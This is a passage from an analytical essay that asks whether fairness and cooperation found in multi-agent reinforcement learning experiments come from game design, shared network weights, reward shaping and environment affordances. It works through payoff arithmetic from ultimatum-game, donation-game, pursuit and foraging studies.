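|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | close to 100 per cent |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | about 80 per cent |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | about half |

The rule is crude, since a proposer that learns slowly may need many refusals, but it gives the right order. It also fits a separate run with l at 0.3, where fair and low outcomes were about equally common at a γ of 0.6, which equals 0.3/0.5. On this account, the responder holds out when that is profitable, not because it objects to an unequal division. It settles for 0.45 more readily than for 0.1 because it has less to gain by holding out.

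Zheng and colleagues point out that people behave similarly, usually accepting offers above 45 per cent and often rejecting those below 20. The resemblance doesn't show that the agents were aiming at equality, though it may well tell us something about people.

### Where the half comes from

The agents cannot tell that the middle option is fair. A Q-learner represents the three offers as columns in a table and their payoffs as numbers, and its update never compares one player's share with the other's. Because the high offer disappears early, the agents are left choosing between the low offer and whatever the designer has placed in the middle.

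What if the middle offer were 0.6? An appendix to the paper makes it possible to work out part of the answer. Zheng and colleagues consider a proposer that has settled into making low offers and meets a refusal because the responder is trying out a higher minimum. They ask when this refusal lowers the proposer's estimate for the low offer so far that the middle offer looks better. If m stands for the middle offer, a proposer that always offers l and always succeeds expects (1 − l)/(1 − γ) in total, and one that always offers m expects (1 − m)/(1 − γ). The refusal pays nothing and leads, on their assumptions, to middle offers from then on. The estimate for the low offer therefore falls to

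(1 − α)(1 − l)/(1 − γ) + αγ(1 − m)/(1 − γ)

It drops to the level of the middle offer when

α = (m − l)/((1 − l) − γ(1 − m))

With a learning rate above this value, one refusal is enough to change the proposer's choice. Zheng and colleagues apply the condition only to a middle offer, m, of 0.5. Using other values of m is an inference from their derivation, not a result they report, but the expression is not specific to 0.5. The same is true of the responder's condition from the previous table, which becomes γ ≥ l/m.

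| Middle offer | Learning rate above which one refusal moves the proposer | Smallest γ at which one refusal pays the responder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Both columns use l = 0.3, and the middle one uses γ = 0.9. As the middle offer rises, it becomes harder to get the proposer to change its offer, and the responder has more reason to try. Both changes are smooth, with no jump or turning point at an even split.

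These numbers are only a rough guide. The formula for α covers only the proposer, and Zheng and colleagues say that the same method fails for the responder, so the last column rests on the much cruder calculation above. The formula also doesn't mark the region where fairness emerges. Fair play was most common at learning rates around 0.1, far below any value in the table. At that rate, a single refusal would not shift a settled proposer. The agents in the simulations seem to have branched towards one outcome or the other early, before their estimates settled. The table therefore can't predict that agents would adopt 0.6 as readily as 0.5. It does suggest that an agent given a middle offer of 0.6 would face the same kind of problem and might well solve it the same way, though nobody would call that result fair.

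The most direct check would be to run the simulation again with a different middle offer, or with a hundred possible offers instead of three. Zheng and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem by listing the discrete options as a limitation, and they expect deep reinforcement learning to extend the model to continuous ones. In the group's September 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues kept the same three offers. In their review, Zheng and colleagues describe another model, in which agents on a grid learn to raise, lower or keep their current offers and minimums. It produced more fairness than copying did, particularly when the steps for adjusting offers and minimums differed in size. This is some evidence that fairness among Q-learners doesn't depend on a fixed set of offers, though fairer offers on average are a weaker finding than offers that settle at half.

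Older work on copying also shows that a finer set of strategies need not remove fairness. Szolnoki (2012), in *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, placed players on a spatial grid and varied how exactly they could copy a neighbour's strategy. The fairest outcome came with the most accurate copying, which amounts to a continuous range of strategies. However, *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game* (2012) reports that making the strategies discrete was enough by itself to produce much more varied dynamics. Neither result carries over directly to agents that learn from their own rewards, but together they suggest that the set of strategies on offer may affect the results.

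*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave agents even fewer options. An agent could keep 0.9 and offer 0.1, or split evenly. The agents began with low offers and moved towards even ones, which were more likely to succeed. By the last round of one game, the first player was making the even offer 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. The shift during training shows the agent responding to refusals, but the final percentage is very little evidence of a taste for equality. An agent that wanted to offer just enough to avoid a refusal would also have had to offer half, because there was no option between 0.1 and an even split.

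A designer can also move the "fair" level by changing how the other players behave. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, simulated people who play the ultimatum game and copy those who earn more. On their own, these simulated people ended up offering nothing and accepting anything. Cimpeanu and Stewart then added a minority of programmed agents, which accepted offers with a probability that rose steeply around a chosen level. These agents also tried to guess each person's minimum and offer exactly that, which rewarded people for demanding more.

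In the main runs, the modellers set the level at 0.25. Some populations settled on offers close to a quarter, others stayed at zero, and in a third group people made good offers to the machines but refused every offer from one another. When the level was 0.5, the population could settle on an even split. The learning process was the same in each case, and the share people came to offer followed the level the modellers had picked.

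### What the players can see and remember

The 85 per cent depends on what the proposer knows as well as on the menu. In the original game, the proposer knows the minimum that the responder set in the last round. In ordinary life, a proposer learns whether the other side accepted, but rarely the least it would have accepted.

Zhang and colleagues tried a version in which the proposer sees only its own previous offer, while the responder still sees both choices. When neither agent had a fairness reward, they converged on the low offer and the low minimum. The payoffs, menu and learning rule were the same, so changing what the proposer saw turned a mostly fair result into a wholly unfair one. Fair offers returned once the responder received a large enough fairness bonus, even though the proposer was still rewarded only for its payoff.

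The claim that outside factors are not needed is reasonable when the comparison is with models that rely on reputation or neighbourhoods, because Zheng and colleagues did obtain even offers from agents that only pursued their own rewards. But in a test of whether agents discover fairness, seeing the other player's minimum is an outside factor, as are the fixed partner and the menu of options. Zheng and colleagues accept part of this in their review, where they call designing realistic perception for agents a core challenge for the field and note that other learning models may reproduce the same patterns.

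The strategies open to the players matter as well. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) studied evolving populations in a repeated game with only two levels, an even split and a share close to nothing. They set the higher level at 0.5 because they regard any other division as unfair. A player in either role could always choose the high level, always choose the low one, copy its partner's previous choice, or do the opposite. Copiers began with the high level.

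Two copiers meet at the even split in every round, so a copying proposer keeps 1 − h, where h is now the higher of the two levels. Suppose a mean proposer, which always offers the low share l, meets a copying responder. The responder refuses in the first round because it starts with a high demand, and then copies the low offer and accepts it ever after. The mean proposer's average, weighted by the chance that each round takes place, is γ(1 − l). Copying proposers therefore earn more as long as

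γ < (1 − h)/(1 − l)

With h at 0.5 and l at 0.05, the critical value is about 0.53. If Mandal and colleagues had set h, the higher level, at 0.6, the critical value would have been about 0.42, and at 0.4 it would have been about 0.63. The formula works for any pair of levels and doesn't treat half as special.

When Mandal and colleagues simulated two populations of 50, starting with everyone unfair, fair play was more common with a γ of 0.3 than with 0.9. Patience therefore had the opposite effect to the one it has on Q-learners. The difference comes from what the responders can do. A Q-learner can learn that repeated refusal raises its payoff, and it gains more from refusing the more it values future rewards. A copying responder gives in after one refusal, so a longer game only gives a mean proposer more rounds in which to profit. Responders that always demanded half did better against mean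 proposers in long games, and together with copying proposers they accounted for most of the fairness that survived. But no fair pairing in the model was stable against an invasion by copying proposers and responders that always accepted the low share.

A general claim that patient agents discover fairness would thus be true of one of these models and false of the other.

### Equal partners and well-chosen games

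Equality can also come from the symmetry of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation gives both players 3 because the designer gave them the same table. Suppose the designer doubles all of A's payoffs and leaves B's unchanged. A's threshold for cooperation under permanent retaliation is now (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), which is still 0.5. Both agents have the same reasons to cooperate as before, so whatever they learned about cooperation still applies, but A now earns 6 per round and B earns 3.

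Equal bargaining power works in a similar way. In a standard model of bargaining, two players take turns to propose a division of 1, and each round of delay shrinks what is left in their eyes. The one who proposes must give the other at least what it could get by refusing and proposing next. If A would keep x when proposing and B would keep y, then 1 − x = γ_B × y and 1 − y = γ_A × x, which gives

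x = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_A γ_B)

With both discount factors at 0.9, the first proposer keeps about 0.53, and the split gets closer to half as both players become more patient. If B's discount factor is 0.8 instead, A keeps about 0.71. Two selfish players with equal patience will come close to an even split because neither can outwait the other. Experimenters usually give all their agents the same discount factor for convenience, and this may be enough to produce near-equal shares in any game where agents can hold out.

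The choice of game also matters. In the stag hunt, two players each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or to forage for mushrooms. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, used a version in which hunting together pays 2 each, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone pays −2, −6 or −10, depending on the setting. Hunting together is best for both players, and neither gains by switching to foraging, so each needs to trust that the other will hunt but doesn't have to sacrifice anything.

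The designer's choice of payoffs determines how confident an agent must be that the other player will hunt before hunting is the better choice. The probability must be above 0.75 in the mildest of the three settings used and above about 0.92 in the harshest. If hunting alone had a payoff of zero, the threshold would be 0.5. Agents that start by choosing at random would tend to forage in all three settings, and would be on the borderline in the zero-payoff case.

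Wang and colleagues found that a new option could change the outcome. They let each agent give part of its reward to the other while it chose. In a single round a gift can only cost the giver, and they prove that no agent gives anything once play has settled. Yet agents trained with this option learned to hunt together more often, because gifts early in training made hunting less risky for the one who received them. The agents remained selfish throughout. An observer who saw only the trained agents would find them cooperating and not giving gifts, and could easily overlook the part that gifts had played. (Since both hunting together and foraging together give equal payoffs, the experiment is evidence about cooperation and not about fair division.)

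Researchers naturally study games of this kind, because they would learn little about how sharing arises from a game in which sharing never pays. But treating these games as a fair sample can mislead. If researchers mostly study repeated games between equals, in which refusal hurts both sides and an even split is one of the options, then a long list of positive results may reflect their choice of games as much as what learners tend to find.

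Defenders of these experiments can reply that real interactions have structure too. Mandal and colleagues compare their game to wage negotiations between an employer and a long-term employee, and to repeated dealings between a buyer and a seller, where earlier offers and demands shape later ones. They also cite experiments in which chimpanzees divided rewards equally when they needed a partner's cooperation to get them. People and other social animals developed their habits in a world with repeated interactions, mutual need and the power to refuse. If fairness is a solution to a problem that arises under these conditions, an experiment has to include them.

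This seems right, so payoffs that reward fair dealing don't by themselves disqualify an experiment. The experiment can then support only the narrower claim that learners find even splits when they meet repeatedly, can refuse, and have similar power. That would still be worth knowing, and it would fit the view that part of morality follows from the problem of living together. But some of the designs also differ from real life. Employers can often wait longer than the people they hire, and people negotiating a wage don't have to choose between 30, 50 and 80 per cent.

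## Does giving all agents one network build in equal treatment?

Selfish bargainers who are equally patient can end up close to an even split, and agents that share a network have far more in common than patience. Any change that training makes to one agent also changes all the others. This can make their earnings equal even if their rewards don't depend on equality, and under some training methods it can also make them cooperate.

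Engineers share weights mainly to save time. Ten agents with separate networks must each learn that apples are worth picking, whereas any agent's experience with a shared network trains them all. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *SocialJax*, a suite of simulated social dilemmas, that sharing speeds up training but that separate networks keep the agents from converging on uniform conventions. Weng and Lee (2026) observe in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often regard sharing as a benign engineering choice.

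### Equal on average, whatever the policy does

Suppose two agents follow the same policy in a game with two starting places, one near an orchard and one further away. The agent that starts nearer collects 9 apples, and the other collects 3. If a coin decides who starts where, each agent's expected total is (9 + 3)/2, or 6. Now suppose training makes the policy greedier, so that the nearer agent takes 12 apples and the other gets none. Each agent's expected total is still 6. This equality depends only on both agents having the same policy and the same chance of each starting place.

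The equality is only in the totals, as it was for the two copies that took turns as proposer in the ultimatum game. After 100 rounds of the greedier version, each agent will have 600 apples, give or take about 60. If agent A always starts near the orchard, A will get all 1,200 with the same weights.

For the argument from convergence, two copies of one network that treat each other alike are one learner counted twice.

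### Teams with a proof of fairness

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, turned the symmetry into a theorem. They studied teams of pursuers that chase an evader, and defined team fairness as

I(R; Z) = 0

where R stands for the rewards credited to the agents and Z for their identities. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose there are three pursuers and we record only which of them makes each capture. If one pursuer makes every capture, knowing a pursuer's identity tells us whether it made the capture, and I is about 0.92 bits. If each makes a third of the captures, identity tells us nothing and I is 0.

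The proof begins with pursuers that have identical weights. If two of them swap places, they also swap actions, because each now faces what the other faced before. Mathematicians call a policy with this property equivariant. If the pursuers are equally fast and otherwise identical, swapping their places and actions also swaps their rewards. If the swapped starting positions are also as likely as the original ones, any set of rewards is as likely as the same set with the two pursuers exchanged, so a pursuer's identity doesn't help predict its reward.

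The designer supplies the symmetry through the weights, the pursuers' abilities and the starting positions. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy does. Grupen and colleagues also tested a hand-written policy that sends each pursuer straight at the evader, and it scored as fair although it involved no coordination.

Their experiments show what can happen without shared weights. Three pursuers with separate networks trained for 125,000 episodes while the researchers slowed them from 1.2 times the evader's speed to 0.4 times. A capture added 50 points to the reward, and each step without one subtracted 0.1. When each pursuer was rewarded only for its own captures, the team's success rate fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader. When every pursuer received the team's total reward, the team maintained its success rate even when slowed to half the evader's speed. It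 did this by having two pursuers herd the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The researchers had not assigned these roles.

A shared reward thus produced teamwork but not an even division of captures. In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) concludes that mutual reward is necessary for sophisticated coordination but doesn't by itself give agents an incentive to be fair. One could object that these pursuers were never treated unequally, since each received the same total reward in training, no matter who made the captures. Whether the uneven division counts as unfair depends on whether making a capture is a benefit or just a task.

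Shared weights spread the captures much more evenly, as the theorem predicts, but the team's success dropped sharply once the pursuers' speed fell below about 0.9 times the evader's. Grupen and colleagues explain that the pursuers could no longer take on fixed roles, because pursuers with the same weights choose the same action in the same situation. The teams with separate networks also scored as fairer at low speeds, but this was because they caught the evader less often, which left fewer captures to distribute unevenly.

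### One change, two players

Symmetry makes agents' earnings equal, but not necessarily high. Sharing one network can also affect whether agents cooperate, through a separate effect that is easiest to see in the donation game, where each player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

If you cooperate with probability p and your partner with probability q, you earn 3q − p on average. If q stays the same, each extra time you cooperate lowers your payoff by 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if both players run the same weights, q equals p. Your average payoff is then 3p − p, or 2p, so each extra time you cooperate raises your payoff by 2.

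In an intermediate case, a rare mutation makes its carriers cooperate in a population of defectors, and a carrier's partner is also a carrier with probability r. The carrier earns 2 with probability r and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3r − 1. Defectors almost never meet a carrier, so they earn about 0. The mutation therefore does better than defection when r is above one third.

This is an instance of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. An act can spread if its benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds its cost to the actor. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a lioness that feeds her sister's starving cub. If this saves one cub, costs her an expected quarter of a cub, and relatedness is one half,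 the weighted benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.25. Two agents with the same weights have a relatedness of 1.

### What each training method compares

Agents that share a network may or may not learn to cooperate, depending on how the training method calculates updates to the network.

Policy gradient methods, which are widely used in reinforcement learning, make an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than usual. Suppose the shared network cooperates half the time, and each agent's choice is a separate random draw. Agent A earns 0.5 on average when it cooperates and 1.5 when it defects, because its partner is equally likely to cooperate in either case. The method therefore makes cooperation less likely, and agent B's experience pushes the same weights in the same direction. Both agents change together at every step, but the algorithm never measures the effect of this joint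 change. As the probability of cooperation falls from one half to zero, each agent's average earnings fall from 1 to 0.

If each agent instead receives the team's total, the same method favours cooperation. The two players together earn an average of 3 when A cooperates and 1 when A defects. This difference of 2 would be the same if the agents had separate networks.

In evolutionary search, by contrast, the researcher alters the weights slightly, loads the altered version into both agents and measures their earnings. If the alteration raises the chance of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.6, each agent's average earnings rise from 1 to 1.2, so the search keeps it. The search would select cooperation even if it scored only one agent by its own earnings, because that agent's partner always has the same alteration.

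| Training method | What it compares | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, own reward, separate networks | One agent's actions, with its partner unchanged | −1 |
| Policy gradient, own reward, shared network | The same | −1 |
| Policy gradient, team reward | The effect of one agent's action on the total | 2 |
| Evolutionary search, partner has the same change with probability r | Versions of the weights | 3r − 1 |
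| Evolutionary search, both players always share weights | Versions of the weights | 2 |

These figures are for single rounds, where agents cannot retaliate. They also explain why cooperation did well when all the players in a game used the same reward network in the earlier experiment that evolved reward networks for Cleanup and Harvest.

Guo and colleagues used PPO, a policy gradient method, to train agents with shared weights in nine environments. Their results fit the second and third rows. Agents that received their own rewards mostly learned to be selfish, while a common reward usually led to higher returns for the group. Sharing weights did not solve the dilemmas, so we can't dismiss cooperation in an experiment just because the agents shared a network. We also need to know what reward they received and how the algorithm used it.

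### Copies that always move together

The table leaves out an important case, in which shared weights lead to cooperation even though learners pursue only their own rewards. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that two players that remember the previous round and share one Q-table can start out always defecting and learn to cooperate.

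The simplest version has no exploration, so each player always takes the action with the higher estimate. Both players begin in the same situation and read the same table, so they either both cooperate or both defect, and neither ever exploits the other.

We can apply their conditions to the donation game with a discount factor of 0.6. Suppose the table starts with these estimates:

| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
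|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3.5 |

The players start by defecting, which earns them nothing, so the estimate of 1.5 falls. Once it drops below 1, both switch to cooperating in the same round and earn 2 each. In the next round they defect, because 3.5 is more than 3, and then they cooperate again. While they alternate, the estimate of 3.5 falls towards 1.875. Once it drops below 3, they also start cooperating after mutual cooperation, so they cooperate in every round from then on.

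The result depends partly on the designer's starting values. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 0, the players would have kept defecting forever. Bertrand and colleagues call suitable values "optimistic enough", meaning they start above what the agents' current behaviour can deliver. But the main reason for the result is that the players never encounter the outcome that makes the game a dilemma, so in their experience the choice is between 2 each and 0 each.

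Exploration, in which each player sometimes picks the other action at random, breaks this link. A player that tries cooperating this way will usually do so alone and lose 1. Bertrand and colleagues prove that cooperation remains very likely if exploration and the learning rate are small enough. But when they set the exploration rate to 0.2 in their simulations, the players did not learn to cooperate.

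Agents can also learn to cooperate without sharing a table. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners cooperated "most of the time", and retaliation can sustain cooperation between separate agents in repeated games. The proof, however, relies on both players using the same table. Bertrand and colleagues are interested in the question because of pricing software. Cooperation between rival sellers means keeping prices high, which economists call collusion, so copies of a pricing program can treat one another well while customers pay more.

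### Nine hundred agents with one network

Weng and Lee provide the most direct evidence that sharing a network can fail to sustain cooperation. They placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. All the agents shared one deep Q-network, a neural network used in place of a Q-table. Each agent saw only its own and its neighbours' last moves, and its reward was its own average payoff. The agents trained for 95,000 steps, and Weng and Lee then measured cooperation over another 5,000 with learning switched off. They repeated each setting with 30 random seeds.

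Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. A lone defector got 1 + D and its partner got −D, where D ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. With little exploration during training, cooperation was high even when the payoffs favoured defection. As exploration increased, cooperation fell steadily, and it fell most in the games with the largest D. Bigger networks, other optimisers and larger populations did not prevent the decline.

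Weng and Lee then divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. For each level of exploration, they recorded the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a cutoff. With one network for all agents, this value kept falling as exploration rose. With ten, it fell at first and then partly recovered. They conclude that limiting network sharing reduces the damage that exploration does.

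That conclusion needs a large qualification because the ten groups cooperated far less to begin with. Weng and Lee therefore set the cutoff at 15 per cent for them, compared with 55 per cent for the single network, and note that only the trends are comparable. The grouped agents were less sensitive to strong exploration, but they had much less cooperation to lose. The experiment does not show that agents with separate networks cooperate better. The low starting level might even suggest that sharing a network had helped cooperation, since an agent in a random group of 90 has the same network as a given neighbour only about one time in ten.

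Weng and Lee argue that exploration did so much damage because the single network receives conflicting signals from agents in different circumstances, so its estimates no longer show when cooperating is worthwhile. The gap between its estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased, although training remained stable. Work by Bertrand and colleagues suggests that random choices may also do damage by stopping the copies from moving together.

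Another test favours Weng and Lee's explanation. When they gave the network the current level of exploration and the progress of training as inputs, cooperation no longer declined as exploration rose. This information could help the network distinguish a neighbour's accidental defection from a habitual one, but it doesn't make the agents' random choices match. The test doesn't rule out the other cause, and both may well have contributed.

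### Relatedness written into the reward

A designer can also give agents with separate weights the effect of shared ones by adding other agents' payoffs to each agent's reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, did this with an artificial version of kinship. Each agent has a string of genes, and the relatedness h of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match. For example, the strings 1111 and 1110 have an h of three quarters. In a game between two agents, each agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other's.

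In the donation game, cooperating then changes an agent's reward by 3h − 1, the same expression as before with h in place of r. In the evolutionary case, r describes how likely a partner is to carry the same change, whereas h is a number in a formula, and the genes affect behaviour only through that formula.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward on 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants each. The agents learned separately and could recognise each opponent, but couldn't see its genes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents above the level of relatedness that Hamilton's rule predicts. At a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, that would mean opponents that match on at least three of the six genes. Without the added reward, every agent defected, so the cooperation came from the reward and not from the agents' ability to recognise one another.

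In a second experiment, the agents could not tell their opponents apart, and each learned one way of treating everyone. They lived in eight communities, each with its own genotype. Agents cooperated more when they had fewer connections to strangers outside their own community. Some cooperation appeared even without the kinship reward.

Guo and colleagues used the simpler mixture of an agent's own reward and the others', without the genes. They varied how much another agent's reward counted relative to one's own. In the donation game, cooperating is the more rewarding choice at any ratio above one third. In their version of Cleanup, the group's return was 0 when agents kept all their own rewards and 1,260 at a ratio of one quarter. It reached 1,780 at one half, then fell to 970 when all rewards were common. They suggest that a fully common reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of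 its own actions helped.

None of these rewards has to produce equal treatment. Butler and Egerstedt adapted Hamilton's rule for robots by defining relatedness as the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of a robot's own. In one simulation, two robots had to swap places, and when the designers made the blue robot's task less important, it backed away from its goal to let the red one pass and then took the longer detour.

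### Looser links between agents

Agents with separate networks may still learn from a shared replay buffer, a store of past experience that the training algorithm samples repeatedly. A short description of the experiment may not mention this. Networks that train on one another's experience tend to become alike, which restores some of the symmetry in their earnings. But sharing a buffer gives the agents no particular reason to cooperate, because each stored record still pairs an agent's action with that agent's own reward.

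A central critic is a network that receives information from all the agents during training and estimates how much reward to expect. Guo and colleagues found that agents trained with one did well in Cleanup, and they credit the critic's access to everyone's information. The quantity the critic estimates probably matters at least as much. In the donation game, a critic that predicts the agents' total reward would favour cooperation, whereas one that predicts each agent's own reward would only give the agent a more accurate estimate of the 1 it loses by cooperating.

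Some researchers occasionally copy the weights of successful agents into others. This makes the agents alike, and its effect on cooperation depends on how the researcher defines success. Copying agents with high individual earnings can spread a defector that exploits its neighbours, while copying pairs with high joint earnings favours cooperators.

Two separate networks can still develop alike if they start with the same weights. Suppose each player in the shared Q-table example had its own table with the same starting estimates. Without exploration, both would make the same move, receive the same payoff and update their tables in the same way, so the tables would stay identical for the whole run. Random exploration would normally make the tables diverge, but not if the experimenter gave both agents the same sequence of random numbers. A shared exploration schedule, such as the one Weng and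 Lee used, has a weaker effect. It makes the agents increase or reduce their exploration at the same time, but each still draws its own actions.

Grupen and colleagues gave the pursuers separate networks and deliberately linked them through an adjustable penalty for choosing different actions from one another. A stronger penalty spread captures more evenly among the pursuers. It reduced the team's performance only slightly when the pursuers had at least 0.8 times the evader's speed, but much more when they were slower. The penalty did not depend on captures or rewards, so the pursuers became "fairer" only by acting more alike.

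Designers can give each agent an identifying number as part of what it observes. Rosseau and colleagues note that one shared network can then learn a different policy for each agent. The symmetry argument no longer holds, because two agents that swap places still have different numbers and may act differently. For example, the network can learn that agent 1 herds and agent 2 captures, or that agent 1 takes nine apples and agent 2 takes three.

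Labels may not remove the link entirely. The agents still share most of their weights, so what one learns affects how the others behave, and the network may learn to ignore labels that don't help it earn more reward. If labelled agents still end up equal, this is somewhat better evidence than equality among unlabelled copies, which had no way to treat one another differently. Even without labels, a network may be able to tell its agents apart. For example, if agent A always starts on the left and the network can see A's position, the network can use that position to identify A.

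## What is imported from human life through the world and the training text?

Even when a designer gives each agent its own network and rewards it only for its own apples, the agents live in a world that somebody built, often by copying human life. Agents that run on language models have also learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness.

### Worlds modelled on human problems

Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple games, reproduce problems that social scientists have studied in people for decades. Cleanup is a public-goods problem, in which someone has to give up time to clear the water for everyone's benefit. In Harvest, a commons problem, players can ruin a shared orchard if each takes a little too much. Hughes and colleagues give the human examples of maintaining irrigation systems together and sharing a local fishery. They included the fining beam because costly punishment matters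 so much when people face such dilemmas.

In Harvest, restraint is valuable because of four regrowth probabilities the designers set. At each step, an apple grows back on an empty spot with probability 0.05 if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains and 0 if none does. If the nearby apples stay in place, regrowth takes 20 steps on average with three of them and 200 with one, in an episode of only 1,000 steps. If the designers had set the probability at 0.05 regardless of how many apples were nearby, picking quickly would not reduce later harvests, and agents would have no reason to learn restraint.

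Hughes and colleagues checked that both games, Harvest and Cleanup, were dilemmas. They made some agents cooperate in Harvest by preventing them from picking apples where they were scarce, and made some defect in Cleanup by removing their ability to clean. Then they compared what cooperators and defectors earned. This is good practice for a study of cooperation, but it also means they deliberately chose worlds with the kind of problem that, according to the theories they cite, fairness norms help people solve.

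### What each ability makes easy

An affordance is an action or observation that the environment makes available. The affordances a designer provides affect which behaviours agents are likely to learn. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning is good at strengthening weak behaviours and bad at finding ones that never occur by chance. Agents in the apple games have between eight and ten actions. If one of eight actions were "share", an agent acting at random would choose it about once in 8 steps. If sharing instead took a particular series of five actions, such as turning, walking three steps and putting an apple down, random behaviour would produce it about once in 32,768 attempts.

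| What the designer supplies | Fair conduct it makes easy to learn | Other conduct it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing | Taking no more than others will tolerate | Extortion |
| Giving | Sharing a surplus | Buying favours |
| Seeing others' earnings | Closing gaps | Attacking whoever is ahead |
| Recognising individuals | Returning favours and refusing cheats | Favouritism |
| Choosing partners | Offering enough to keep a partner | Shutting out agents with little to offer |
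| Reputation | Helping those who help others | Excluding a group with a bad name |

None of these abilities guarantees the fair conduct beside it. The ordinary agents in Cleanup and Harvest had the same fining beam as the inequity-averse ones and still did badly. An agent that fires the beam loses 1 point of reward, while the whole group shares the benefit of deterring a greedy neighbour. Hughes and colleagues also built a game in which one player starts with twice as many apples as the other and can press a button to give the other player more without reducing its own supply. A selfish agent gains nothing by pressing the button, and the ordinary agents behaved accordingly.

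Choosing partners can have a much stronger effect. Mandal and colleagues describe models of the ultimatum game in which reputations help players select partners, which discourages selfish offers. How far partner choice raises offers depends on whether proposers or responders are scarce. Suppose two proposers each have 10 to divide, and a single responder deals with whichever offers more. An offer of 5 loses to an offer of 6, which loses to an offer of 7, and the winning offer climbs towards 10. If two responders compete for one proposer's offer instead, the winning responder gets almost nothing. Agents can learn to behave in these ways without any view about fairness. A designer who happens to include equal numbers of proposers and responders removes the scarcity that would push the division to either extreme.

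### Who decides what counts as a violation?

Punishment can support a fair rule only if agents punish the right acts. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) studied how agents learn to enforce and obey rules. The experiment avoids two of the earlier confounds because each agent had its own network and the reward contained no term for others' welfare.

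Eight agents at a time foraged for berries worth 4 points each. Berries were plentiful, so the agents did not need to compete for them. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent earned only 1 point for each further berry. The delay made it hard for an agent to learn which berry had caused the harm.

Agents could also fire a beam at a neighbour. The agent that fired lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some runs the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour, which the others could see but it could not. An agent that fired at a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In a third set of runs, the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo, and they call this the silly rule.

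Agents avoided the poison better when it was taboo, and their groups earned more. Groups earned even more when the silly rule added a second taboo. Köster and colleagues explain that the second taboo gives agents more practice in punishing, a skill that transfers from one rule to another. Better enforcement then makes it easier for each agent to learn what to avoid.

The environment decided what counted as a violation, so the agents never had to judge whether an act was wrong. An agent that eats a harmless taboo berry gains 4 points and risks losing 35, so the berry is not worth eating if the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11 per cent, whether or not eating it hurts anyone. The agents would probably learn to enforce equal shares if the environment marked those that took more than an equal share, and to enforce hoarding if it marked those that gave food away.

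Köster and colleagues say they fixed the content of the rules so that they could study enforcement and compliance separately. They compare the marking to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" declared acts unlawful and left enforcement to others. Their experiment is good evidence that simple learners can learn enforcement from raw pixels, without a built-in model of rules or violations, but it gives no indication of which rules they would arrive at by themselves.

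### What had to be in place before agents traded

Trade seems a better candidate for something agents could discover, because both sides gain. Johanson and colleagues designed a world called Fruit Market so that trade would be very profitable for both sides, if the agents could work out how to do it. Half the agents are good at producing apples but get more reward from eating bananas, and the other half are good at producing bananas but prefer apples.

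The agents started from random networks. When they could hand over fruit only through general actions such as "drop" or "give", they did not learn to trade. An agent has no reason to give fruit away until others have learned to give something back. According to *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which discusses the same experiments, agents that could drop and pick up items learned to avoid giving them away.

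Trade appeared when the designers supplied it as a complete action. An agent could broadcast one of nineteen ready-made offers to exchange a set amount of one fruit for a set amount of the other. Once another agent agreed, the environment swapped the fruit in a single step.

The automatic swap removes the dilemma from the donation game, in which a giver loses 1 point and the other player gains 3. Without the swap, an agent does best by taking and giving nothing. With it, neither agent can take without giving, so any exchange is honest and the only possible results are 2 points each or 0 each.

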